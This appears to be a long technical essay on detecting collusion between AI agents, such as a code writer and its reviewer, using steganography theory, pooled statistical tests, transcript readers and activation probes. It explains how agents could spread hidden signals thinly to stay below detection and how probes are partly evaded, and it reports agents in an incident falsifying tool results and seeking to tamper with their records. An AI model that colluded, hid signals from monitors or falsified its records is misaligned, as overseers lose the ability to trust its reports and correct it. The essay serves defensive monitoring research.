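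Their score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random answers score about 1. On a question with five options, answers that always match score 5, and a score of 2.5 means half of all pairs match. The table gives the averages for people, three Llama models from Meta, and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Group | Amsterdam, pick | Amsterdam, coordinate | Nottingham, pick | Nottingham, coordinate |
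|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

People matched only slightly more often than chance when they picked what they liked, and much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models matched almost as often when nobody asked them to coordinate as when someone did, so their agreement seems to come mostly from shared habits and not from reasoning about a partner. More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often produced a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which fails if its partner sees the options in a different order.

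Models from one family matched substantially more often than a mixed group did. This raises concern about monitors that use the same model as the agents they watch, since they are even more alike than the different versions of Llama in the study. It also makes collusion harder to detect, because a writer and reviewer built on one model will make many of the same choices without colluding.

A short shared instruction could make a large difference. When Aharon and colleagues told models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only Canadian province on the list. The score for picking rose to 4.96, meaning about 99% of pairs matched. A line in a shared notes file could plausibly have a similar effect. But the same instruction lowered Qwen's average for coordinating on the Nottingham questions from 2.14 to 1.69, so a hint that works for one choice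 may not work for another.

The study doesn't test most of what matters for long trajectories. Each answer was a single choice from a visible list, whereas a coding agent makes hundreds of choices with no indication of which might carry a signal. The models in the main analysis are also well behind the best current ones. Most importantly, the study measured matching, not signalling. Two agents that both choose Ontario have given the same answer, but neither has told the other anything. To send a signal, the writer has to vary its choice according to something the reviewer doesn't know, and the reviewer has to interpret the variation correctly.

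*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026) comes closer to long trajectories and uses current models. Each agent on a triangular grid has one of three roles and should avoid sharing it with any of its six neighbours. The model receives this goal and a die, and it decides whether to roll, how to weight the options and whether to follow the result. Claude Opus 5.5 often gave some weight to an option that was slightly worse for the agent at that moment. When an agent already had the best available role, the model put an average weight of 0.74 on staying, 0.26 on a role with one extra conflict and 0.003 on a role with two. Moves to a slightly worse role can help a group leave an arrangement that no agent can improve alone. Three other models almost never made such moves.

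Separate queries to one model can therefore follow a common policy over many steps without messages or memory. But these agents had an openly stated goal, no monitor to avoid, and no information to pass to one another.

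## Why a signal invisible in one step can show over many

Suppose each code change in the running example contains a choice between two equally good options. An honest writer takes the first option half the time, while a colluding writer takes it 55% of the time because some of its choices carry a signal. A monitor can't learn anything useful from one change. Over a session of 200 changes, the colluding writer takes the first option about 110 times on average, compared with 100 for an honest writer, but an honest writer reaches at least 110 by chance in about 9% of sessions. Over all ten sessions, the colluding writer's expected count is 1,100 and the honest writer's is 1,000. An honest writer would reach 1,100 only about four times in a million.

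The difference between the two writers grows in proportion to the number of changes, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Most of what researchers know about using this difference comes from work on hiding data in images and radio noise.

### Relative entropy and the limit on any test

Relative entropy measures how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart. If P describes honest behaviour and Q describes colluding behaviour, it is

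D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every observation x that the monitor might make. The logarithm compares how likely an observation is under honest and under colluding behaviour, and the sum averages this over what honest agents do. The result is in units called nats, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the choice above, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.005 nats.

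*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) uses relative entropy to measure how well a message is hidden. P is the distribution of covers (objects that could carry a message) with no hidden message, and Q is the distribution of covers that contain one. The hiding method is ε-secure if the relative entropy between P and Q is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

A small ε limits every test, however clever. Any test flags some set of observations, and the probability of that set can differ between honest and colluding agents by at most a quantity called the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, this distance is at most √(ε/2). Therefore

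true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(ε/2).

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this bound to monitors that see agents' messages, tool calls and timing but not the models themselves. With ε = 0.005, the last term is 0.05, so a monitor that wrongly flags one honest step in 1,000 can catch at most 5.1% of colluding steps, and a real monitor will usually catch far fewer.

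### How evidence adds up over steps

If steps are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the relative entropies add, and n steps with ε each have a total of nε. The bound becomes

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(nε/2).

A session of 200 steps has a total of 1 nat, which makes the last term about 0.71. Ten sessions have 10 nats, and the last term is then above 2, so the bound no longer limits anything. This argument therefore can't rule out that a monitor would succeed, but it doesn't prove that one would. Finding out how well a monitor can do requires calculating the results of a particular test.

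Suppose a monitor scores how suspicious each step looks. Scores of honest steps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while scores of colluding steps follow one with mean 0.1 and the same variance. The relative entropy between the two distributions is 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats per step, the same as for the 55% writer.

A per-step monitor might flag any step that scores above 3.09, as one honest step in 1,000 does. It would then flag at least one step in about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of honest 200-step sessions. A colluding step exceeds the threshold slightly more often, about 1.4 times in 1,000, so the monitor would flag about 24% of colluding sessions and barely distinguish them from honest ones.

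A trajectory-level monitor can add up the scores instead. The total has a mean of 0 for an honest session and 20 for a colluding one, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1, in both cases. If the engineers set the threshold so that the monitor again flags 18% of honest sessions, it catches about 69% of colluding ones.

A false-positive rate of 18% is too high for most purposes. At 0.1%, adding up the scores of one session catches only about 5% of colluding sessions, so the engineers need more data. They could test each of the ten sessions separately, with a threshold strict enough to keep the total false-positive rate near 0.1%, or add up all 2,000 scores and run one test.

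| Test | Honest cases flagged | Colluding cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any single step, one session | 18% | 24% |
| Sum of scores, one session | 18% | 69% |
| Sum of scores, one session | 0.1% | 5% |
| Ten separate session tests | 0.1% | 10% |
| One pooled test over ten sessions | 0.1% | 92% |

The separate tests do badly because none of them uses the evidence from the others. A session with a total of 25 is mildly suspicious, and ten in a row are very suspicious, but a monitor that starts over each session registers only ten mild cases. For this reason, Ghanem proposes keeping a summary of each agent's past sessions.

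Missing records weaken the pooled test. Ghanem shows that when the messages' contributions to the relative entropy add, a monitor that sees an independently chosen fraction of the colluding messages gets at most that fraction of the total. If the engineers in the example logged only a quarter of the steps, the pooled test would catch about 20% of colluding cases instead of 92%.

### The square root law

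The same arithmetic limits how much a writer can transmit without much risk of detection. Suppose the writer signals in a share r of its steps and sends a fixed number of bits in each. When r is small, the distribution of its steps shifts in proportion to r, and relative entropy grows with the square of the shift, so ε ≈ cr², where the constant c depends on the carrier. In the example, doubling the mean score from 0.1 to 0.2 raises ε from 0.005 to 0.02.

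If the writer will accept a total relative entropy of at most D over n steps, then

ncr² ≤ D, so r ≤ √(D/(cn)).

The number of bits the writer sends is proportional to nr, which is at most √(Dn/c), so the safe payload grows only as √n. A cover four times as large can hold only twice as much hidden data at the same risk (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021, *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*). In the running example, ten sessions could safely carry about 3.2 times as much as one, so the writer would have to cut its signalling per session by about two thirds.

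A writer that keeps signalling at a constant rate is therefore likely to be caught eventually. But collusion may need only a short message, such as the 11 bits that identify one change in 2,000. If the writer has a fixed m bits to send over n steps, the share of steps it needs is proportional to m/n, and the total relative entropy is proportional to m²/n. This total falls as the trajectory gets longer, so the message becomes harder to detect. Suppose the writer spread the total shift from one session in the example evenly over ten sessions, so that the mean score was 0.01 instead of 0.1. The pooled test would then catch only 0.4% of cases.

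The receiver also has to pick out a faint signal, so the sender and receiver need some advantage over the monitor. *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2014) assumes that they share a secret in advance. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) requires no shared secret but assumes that the monitor receives a noisier signal than the receiver does. If two agents have the same weights, their common habits may act as something like a shared secret. A monitor running the same model has those habits too, which is a reason to use one if the engineers can trust it.

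*The square root law of steganographic capacity* reports experiments on images that tested three hiding methods against four detection methods, with covers and payloads of various sizes. The results were close to what the law predicts. The constant matters as well as the growth rate. El-Arsh and colleagues calculated the safe payload against the best possible detector and found it very small compared with the payloads reported for practical hiding methods. They explain the gap by suggesting that nobody may yet have built a detector that good. A sender facing a real monitor may therefore be able to hide much more than the theory allows.

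### Batch steganography and pooled steganalysis

Spreading a hidden message over many objects is called batch steganography, and combining the evidence from those objects is called pooled steganalysis. Researchers who study images began to treat large collections as a separate problem in the 2000s. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker imagines a criminal who hides a little data in each of many pictures on a hard disk. The police have a good detector for single pictures, but it would wrongly flag many pictures on anyone's disk. In *Steganographer Identification* (2019), Wu warns that false alarms can also hide the guilty person in a network with many users.

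Ker compared three ways to combine the scores, and the sender's best response was different for each:

- The monitor can count how many images have a positive score. The sender should then fill a few images completely, because a huge score counts no more than a slightly positive one.
- The monitor can average the scores, as in the worked example. It then makes no difference how the sender spreads the message.
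- The monitor can use a likelihood-ratio test, which estimates how many images contain data and how much each contains. The sender should then spread a small message thinly but concentrate a larger one in a few images.

Concentrating a message in a few steps can be safer for the writer than spreading it out when extreme scores are common among honest steps. In the worked example, scores follow a normal distribution and an honest step almost never scores 5. If the writer packed a session's total shift into four steps with a mean score of 5 each, the per-step monitor would almost certainly catch it. Extreme scores are much more common among Ker's innocent images, so a few of them are weaker evidence of a hidden message. Agents' scores could resemble either case, and engineers would need to look at honest trajectories to find out which. Until they know, they should check for single extreme steps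 as well as for a raised average.

Ker tested the theory on 14,000 photographs with a simple hiding method. Pooled detection was still poor with 10 images when the average payload was 1% of an image's capacity, with 100 images at 0.3%, and with 1,000 images at 0.1%. In each case it improved rapidly as the number of images grew beyond that. A payload about a third the size took about ten times as many images to detect, as the square root law predicts.

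A monitor doesn't usually know how a sender spreads its message. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, trained a pooling method on six known spreading strategies and tested it without giving it the sender's strategy. It did better than averaging the scores, and nearly as well as a method that was given the strategy. However, the sender always used one of the six training strategies, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against a new one.

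The square root law assumes that hiding data in any part of the cover leaves some detectable trace. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) gave the sender its own detector to find images in which hidden data barely changed the detector's score. The sender put most of the message in those images. When the monitor used the same detector, the safe payload grew roughly as n^0.8, where n is the number of images, in collections of up to 4,096. Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024) had found an exponent of 0.85 over at least tens of thousands of uses in *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*. At n^0.8, ten sessions could safely carry 6.3 times as much as one session, compared with 3.2 times under the square root law.

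The safe payload generally grew more slowly when the two detectors differed, even when the sender had the better one. A sender that trusted a poor detector and filled the images it rated safest sometimes did worse than the square root law. Dworetzky and Fridrich therefore advise the monitor's side to keep its detector secret and make it different from the sender's. This is hard with a same-model monitor, because the writer could judge how suspicious a step looks and would probably reach an answer close to the monitor's. If the result for images carries over, a same-model monitor loses part of the advantage of pooling.

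### When the monitor does not know where to look

A sender can hide even more data if the monitor doesn't know when it will transmit. Bash and colleagues consider a radio sender that can use one of T time slots, each long enough for n symbols. If the monitor knows the slot, the sender can transmit on the order of √n bits without being detected. If the slot is secret, it can transmit on the order of √(n log T) bits, as long as this is less than n. The monitor then has to watch every slot, and the more slots there are, the louder the noise in the loudest one is likely to be. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to raise its threshold, so a stronger signal can go undetected.

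The gain is modest, since the logarithm grows slowly, but it matters when detection is already difficult. Suppose the writer in the worked example signals in only one of the ten sessions. If the engineers knew which one, adding up its scores would catch the writer about 5% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If they have to test all ten sessions separately at the same overall false-positive rate, they catch the writer about 1.1% of the time. Adding up the scores from all ten sessions does worse, at 0.4%, because pooling helps only if most of the pooled data contains the signal, and here nine honest sessions add only noise.

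Detection is also harder when the monitor has to search for the feature of a step that carries the signal. The pooled test in the example assumes that this feature is known. If the monitor instead has to try 1,000 possible features, one of which carries the signal, it needs a correction for the number of tests to keep the total false-positive rate at 0.1%. With a simple correction, its chance of catching the writer falls from 92% to about 39%. With a million features, it falls to about 6%. More data can make up for this. With 20 sessions instead of ten, the search through a million features would succeed about 63% of the time.

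### How agents break the assumptions

These results come from experiments on photographs and proofs about a mathematical model of radio noise, not from measurements of agents. Ghanem has designed an experiment with agents that use tools and keep memory, but has not yet reported any measurements from it. The idea that evidence builds up over an agent's steps is therefore an inference from other fields. The inference is reasonable because the mathematics isn't specific to one kind of cover, but it relies on assumptions about the covers that agents often break.

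The steps of a trajectory are correlated. An agent that lays out one function in a certain way will probably lay out the next one the same way, so the second choice adds little new evidence. Suppose the scores of neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. Then 200 steps provide about as much evidence as 67 independent ones, and the pooled test over ten sessions catches about 31% of colluding cases instead of 92%. If the engineers overlooked the correlation and kept their old threshold, they would flag 3.7% of honest cases instead of 0.1%.

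*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the square root law to covers in which each element depends on the one before. Dependence between steps can also help a monitor. A writer might take each option exactly as often as an honest writer but in an unusual order. The relative entropy would then be zero for each step on its own but positive for the whole sequence.

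A more serious problem is that nobody knows exactly how an honest agent behaves. Suppose an honest agent's mean score is 0.02 instead of the assumed 0, perhaps because the project uses an unusual programming style. The error is negligible for a single step, but it raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to about 1.4% over 2,000 steps, and to about 40% over 20,000. More data therefore produces more false positives, because the monitor gets better at detecting a difference that has nothing to do with collusion.

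Ker ran into this problem with real images. The detector had almost no bias on the main set of photographs, but on some other types it overestimated the hidden data by 0.5% of capacity or more. This looks the same as a sender using 0.5% of every image, and it caused many false positives in the pooled tests. Training the detector on the right type of image removed the bias. Without that training, the monitor has to allow for the largest bias it considers possible, so it misses small payloads. Che and colleagues prove a related result for noisy channels, where the sender can hide on the order of √n bits if the noise levels are known exactly, but a number proportional to n if they are known only to lie within a range.

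For agents, the equivalent of the right type of image is a set of honest trajectories by the same model, with the same tools, on similar tasks. Engineers need to collect a new set whenever the developer updates the model. Comparing against such a set is also a poor way to detect tacit conventions. In the verification game described earlier, agents broke the rule in nearly all trajectories, so a monitor that used these as its baseline for honest behaviour would find nothing unusual, however many it pooled. Engineers who checked against the rule itself could see the violation in a single trajectory. Pooling also adds little for readable channels, so it matters most for hidden codes.

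Even for hidden codes, pooling evidence across steps fails if the sender can match honest behaviour exactly. Then ε is zero, so nε is zero for any number of steps n, and no test does better than chance. The safe payload grows in proportion to n, so the square root law doesn't apply. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* describes such perfect systems as unlikely for complex covers such as digital media, because in practice neither side knows the cover source perfectly.

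That argument may be weaker for language models. A sender can only approximate a camera's noise, because it comes from the physical world, but an honest agent's choices come from the model's own probabilities. A sender built on the same model has access to those probabilities, at least in principle. It would still have to use them accurately while doing its ordinary work, over hundreds of steps that depend on each other. The image and radio results don't show whether an agent can do this.

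The match would also have to cover everything the monitor sees. The writer's choices might look perfectly honest, but the reviewer still has to approve flawed changes that an honest reviewer would reject. If the engineers later learn which changes were flawed, they can check whether the reviewer's mistakes correlate with particular choices by the writer. They need many flawed changes to find such a link, and two agents that collude over only one change would give them a single case.

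## Monitoring whole trajectories instead of single steps

If an agent that writes code colludes with the agent that reviews it, the reviewer's approvals depend on something other than the quality of the code. A monitor can look for signs of this in the agents' actions, the text they write, or their models' internal computations. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly on short tasks with agents instructed to collude, so the results are only a rough guide to how well monitors would detect signals spread over hundreds of steps.

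### Testing whether verdicts depend on the writer's choices

Suppose the engineers in the running example later discover 40 flawed changes. The writer used option A in 20 of them and the equally good option B in the other 20. The reviewer approved 12 of the flawed changes with option A but only 4 of those with option B. Mutual information measures how much knowing the option reduces uncertainty about the verdict:

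I = H(verdict) − H(verdict | option) ≈ 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12 bits.

Even if there is no link, a small sample almost never gives exactly zero bits. With 40 changes, chance alone produces about 0.02 bits on average. To see how unusual their result is, the engineers can repeatedly shuffle the 16 approvals at random among the 40 changes. About 1.1% of shuffles give option A 12 or more approvals.

Ghanem has designed a detector around tests like this. It calculates five kinds of evidence from repeated runs:

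- mutual information between an agent's outputs and the outcome
- whether the results change when the agents' identities are shuffled
- unusual word patterns
- unusual timing
- unusual sequences of tool calls

A classifier combines these into one score, with a threshold that only an agreed share of honest runs exceeds. Agents that hide a signal from one test may still reveal it in another. The identity test suits agents with the same job, such as bidders in an auction. The writer and reviewer have different jobs, so the engineers would shuffle verdicts instead.

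An earlier detector, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), also combines several tests over repeated runs. Ghanem notes that its evaluation involved no tools and covered only a fixed family of codes. Ghanem's own detector is still untested.

A link between options and verdicts can have an innocent cause. The writer may use option A mostly in long changes, where any reviewer misses more flaws. Shuffling verdicts only among changes of similar length would rule this out, but the engineers must first recognize length as a possible cause. They also need a way to identify flawed changes without relying on the reviewer, which was supposed to find them.

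### Carrying evidence from one session to the next

Engineers who repeat an ordinary statistical test after every session, and stop at the first alarm, will get more false positives than the test promises. Rose and colleagues describe a procedure that keeps its promised rate however often the engineers look:

1. After each session, calculate a p-value, which is the probability that honest agents would score at least as high.
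2. Convert it into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 for honest agents. One suitable formula is F(p) = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).
3. Multiply the e-values of all sessions so far.
4. Raise an alarm if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-positive rate.

By Ville's inequality, if the agents are honest, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.1%, the monitor can therefore set its alarm threshold at 1,000.

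In the worked example from the discussion of pooling, an average colluding session has a p-value of about 0.08 and so an e-value of about 1.4. Multiplying the e-values of ten such sessions gives only 33, and it takes 20 sessions to reach 1,000. If the engineers know how far collusion would shift the scores, they can do better by multiplying likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a session's scores are under collusion than under honest work. This would catch about half of colluding pairs by the seventh session and 78% by the tenth. A single test after the tenth session would catch 92%, but it could not catch any pair sooner.

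The guarantee holds only if the engineers know what scores honest agents get, which the pooled test also requires. Rose and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure on agents.

### Measuring which agents gain

Another behavioural monitor checks whether some agents do well at the expense of the rest. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks such as scheduling meetings and allocating software tickets, where a formula gives each agent's reward. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had by changing only its own choice. A suspected group's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the group's own average regret. For example, if two suspects have regrets of 1 and 2 and three other agents have regrets of 4, 5 and 6, the advantage is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

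Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with runs where all messages were public. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models they tested. A language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its rating rose by a point or more for only 2 of the 19. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each monitor responded to 15 of the 19.

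The researchers interpret the difference between 11 and 2 as a sign of hidden collusion. However, any increase in advantage counted, while the rating had to rise by a whole point. If the private channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half the models, and in 11 or more of them about a third of the time. The result for instructed agents is much stronger, since 15 or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. In one of their examples, two agents use the private channel just to avoid picking the same classroom task.

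The measure can still reveal a group's advantage that doesn't show up in total output. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some agents to benefit themselves without reducing the total reward. When the group included the agent that controlled shared resources, it usually gained an advantage, while the hospital did about as well as with honest agents.

Code review is harder to measure this way. *Colosseum* assumes that the monitor knows which agents might be colluding, and that assumption is easy to meet with one writer and one reviewer. But its method also requires the monitor to know the reward that every alternative choice would have produced, and it leaves out memory and delayed effects. Nobody can calculate the regret of approving a change until someone finds out whether the change was sound.

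### Reading transcripts

A language model can read the agents' messages and reasoning, judge whether the agents are colluding, and explain its judgment. Engineers can check that explanation, which they can't do when a monitor outputs only a score. This kind of monitor is the natural choice for an unsanctioned channel, because the messages there are readable.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested transcript readers on simulated committees and code-review boards. Each group discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In the collusion cases, some members had secret instructions to push through the wrong option, such as approving code with a missing access check. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusion case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

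On the committees, two language-model judges scored 0.97 when they read the discussion and the votes, but only 0.67 when they read the discussion alone. The votes were enough to reveal the collusion, since a simple rule that flagged any case with a vote for the wrong option scored 0.99. In code review, where honest boards also approved some of the flawed changes, the same rule caught only 15% of collusion attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A monitor's results can therefore be misleading if it could see the outcome of a task in which honest agents rarely go wrong.

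Monitors that were better at interpreting the discussion would not have helped much before the vote, because in 57% of the committee attempts and 52% of the code-review attempts, no colluding member argued for the wrong option in public. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that had access to which option every member had supported in every round. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 5% of the committee attempts and 36% of the code-review attempts. However, the attempts without public arguments for the wrong option mostly failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful attempts. A monitor meant to catch only successful collusion would therefore have more public evidence to use.

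Hidden codes are harder to detect. Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet examples from the committee discussions they had used to train their own detectors, then tested it on the blackjack game described earlier. It caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

The evidence on tacit conventions is mixed. Rose and colleagues ran a version of the verification game, in which agents approve each other's work. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work without seeing the full log, but Claude Sonnet 5 found only two rounds in which the agents put collusive reasoning into words. On episodes released by the game's designers, Mohsin and Rahman found that a classifier based only on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89, and they describe the collusion there as openly stated. The two teams used different runs and tested for different things, since a word count can pick up any difference in how agents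 explain an approval, even if they never mention a joint plan. In this game, a monitor can check whether the agent saw the log without interpreting the words.

### What OpenAI and METR learned from reading the incident

The agents at OpenAI discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, so reading it was informative, but it was also expensive. METR estimates that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 of credits to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That is about $300 per transcript, including repeated readings and the analysis of the message board. A company running tens of thousands of agents could not afford this for every one, so it would need a cheaper monitor to select which trajectories to read closely.

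The AI analysts that did most of the reading made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The results also depended on how METR phrased the question. With one classifier, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Engineers who rely on such counts should set their criteria in advance and test them on transcripts that people have already labelled.

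Monitors also need to track how serious incidents are, because a count alone would have missed the rise in serious cases that OpenAI found when it reviewed a past training run.

OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails, which these agents ran without, would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. This is plausible because the agents did not hide their plans in their reasoning, although some falsified the record of their actions. But a test on one known incident can't show how often the guardrails would flag honest work, or whether they would catch agents that hid their messages. Staff also failed to act on what they did detect, letting the run continue after they saw the message board in June. OpenAI now plans to monitor its agents' reasoning more widely.

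### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while it processes text. A probe can respond to something an agent never writes down, but running one requires access to the model's internals, so customers who use a closed model over the internet can't do it.

Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which two of four members had instructions to collude. The probe finds the direction in activation space that best separates colluding members from honest ones, then scores each new agent by how far its activations lie along that direction. A second calculation combines the group's scores, for example by taking the highest or by subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. Another method doesn't use these scores and instead measures how similar the agents'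 activations are to one another.

Without further training, the best method for each of four models reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack game with hidden codes, much better than transcript readers achieved. However, the best method varied by model and task, and an engineer has to choose one before knowing which will work best.

The probes did worse on new kinds of task, such as code-review sabotage and slanted news reports. On Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught 38% of these cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. This figure is uncertain because the test had only 36 honest runs, and a single false positive among them would be a rate of almost 3%. The blackjack test had only 20 honest runs.

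### Whether probes detect an instruction or a decision

In Rose and colleagues' training data, every colluding agent had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions along with a note that they had decided not to comply. A probe trained the original way distinguished these refusers from colluders no better than chance (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

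The researchers then trained two better probes. One learned to separate colluders from a broad set of honest agents, including some that refused to collude. The other learned from agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to collude. They also tried a version of the second probe with extra training examples from honest agents that had no instructions to collude.

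| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Same test with the instructions removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to collude against agents that declined (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Committee attempts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 86% | 19% (45% with the extra honest examples) |

The probe trained with refusers catches far more attempts, but it relies mostly on the instructions. It flagged 59% of the colluders that had received the instructions and never acted on them. Removing the instructions gives a probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the drop in the second row, but probably not all of it, because the probe trained on free choices dropped less. On code review, the AUROC of the probe trained with refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

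A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, for example if an attacker has slipped them into an agent's input. It may also detect a goal that the agent acquired in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave them ordinary prompts. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21 to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on free choices flagged no honest runs but caught only 14% of the colluding ones.

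Neither team's probes transferred well to collusion that nobody had asked for. In the verification game, Rose and colleagues' five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50. An agent that slips into a lenient habit may have no secret goal for a probe to find. The colluding blackjack players, however, had instructions and had agreed on their code in private beforehand, so the probes that scored perfectly on hidden codes may have responded to that preparation instead of to the code.

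Agents that know about a probe can partly evade it. When Mohsin and Rahman told the agents about the probe, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and it fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid it. False positives fell almost to zero at the same time, so lowering the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman did not train agents to evade the probe, which would be a harder test.

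Mohsin and Rahman also ran a probe during the discussion. It caught 93% of attempts, usually in the same round in which the instructions arrived. The probe is therefore fast, but this result is little evidence of how well it would detect gradual signals, which don't arrive in a single round. The discussions also lasted only four rounds, whereas the writer in the running example makes 2,000 changes.

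### Whether the record is accurate

A trajectory-level monitor depends on a correct record of what the agents did. METR found that about 7% of its transcripts (at least 96) contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples it found were small and obvious tests. METR did not find subtler or more extensive changes but can't rule them out, because skillful tampering would be hard to detect. Its classifier also missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

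OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. However, a complete transcript can still contain a false result. METR did not find that agents had successfully edited their transcripts afterwards, and the agents showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning.

The transcripts were also incomplete, and METR estimates that they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, which METR had to reconstruct. A monitor looking for signals in the timing of actions would have had to rely on these estimates.

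In the running example, the engineers could guard against false results by rerunning the tests for a sample of changes on a machine the agents can't reach, and by comparing the transcripts with logs kept there. These checks would reveal false test results, but not whether the writer had chosen one of two valid options to send a signal.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms if collusion is rare. Let π be the share of agent pairs that collude, r the share of colluding pairs the monitor catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

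πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a company runs 10,000 writer-reviewer pairs and 10 of them collude. The table applies to these pairs the detection rates that Mohsin and Rahman measured on committees. For the probe trained on free choices, it uses the rates for the better version, which had the extra honest examples.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Colluding pairs caught | Honest pairs flagged | Correct alarms |
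|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained with refusers | 1% | 8.6 | 100 | 8% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 0.1% | 7.0 | 10 | 41% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Probe trained on free choices | 0.1% | 2.4 | 10 | 19% |
| Better of two language-model judges | 1% | 2.5 | 100 | 2% |

The figures for the probe trained with refusers overstate its performance unless the colluding pairs have received instructions. The rows for a 0.1% false positive rate are also uncertain, because at that rate only about four of the 3,894 honest episodes in the larger test set are false positives.

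A company could accept that 92% or even 98% of alarms are false if following them up is cheap. At METR's cost of about $300 per transcript, closely reading one session from each of 100 honest pairs would cost $30,000. If the company responds to an alarm by shutting down a project, it needs a much smaller share of alarms to be false.

A second monitor can raise the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose it catches 80% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If it checked the alarms from the free-choice probe at 1%, 3.6 colluding pairs and about 10 honest ones would remain, so 26% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If the second tends to flag the same honest pairs as the first, it removes fewer false alarms.

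Thresholds also need checking in each new setting. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee task and code review without adjusting it, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate produced 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. The probe still ranked cases well, so the engineers could correct the threshold using honest trajectories from their own project, without examples of collusion.

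### A monitor that shares the writer's model

A same-model monitor that reads the whole trajectory sees all 200 changes in a session, so it receives more of a possible signal than the reviewer. If the writer encodes the signal using habits that copies of the model share, the monitor may be able to decode it too.

A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches could be the best detector available or a third participant in the collusion. A capable and honest copy might recognise a pattern that a different model would overlook. A copy inclined to cooperate with the agent writing the signals would be able to do so. Showing the monitor more of the trajectory therefore helps if it is honest, but increases the risk if it is inclined to collude.

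METR worried that reading about agents working together might make its GPT-5.6 Sol analysts more likely to collude with them.

To depend less on a same-model monitor, the engineers can use a shuffling test, which is a fixed calculation whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive a message is. They can also use a monitor from another model family, which is less likely to share the writer's habits but may understand the code less well. To test the same-model monitor, they can insert trajectories with known collusion and see whether it reports them, but the test is fair only if the monitor can't tell the inserted trajectories from real ones.

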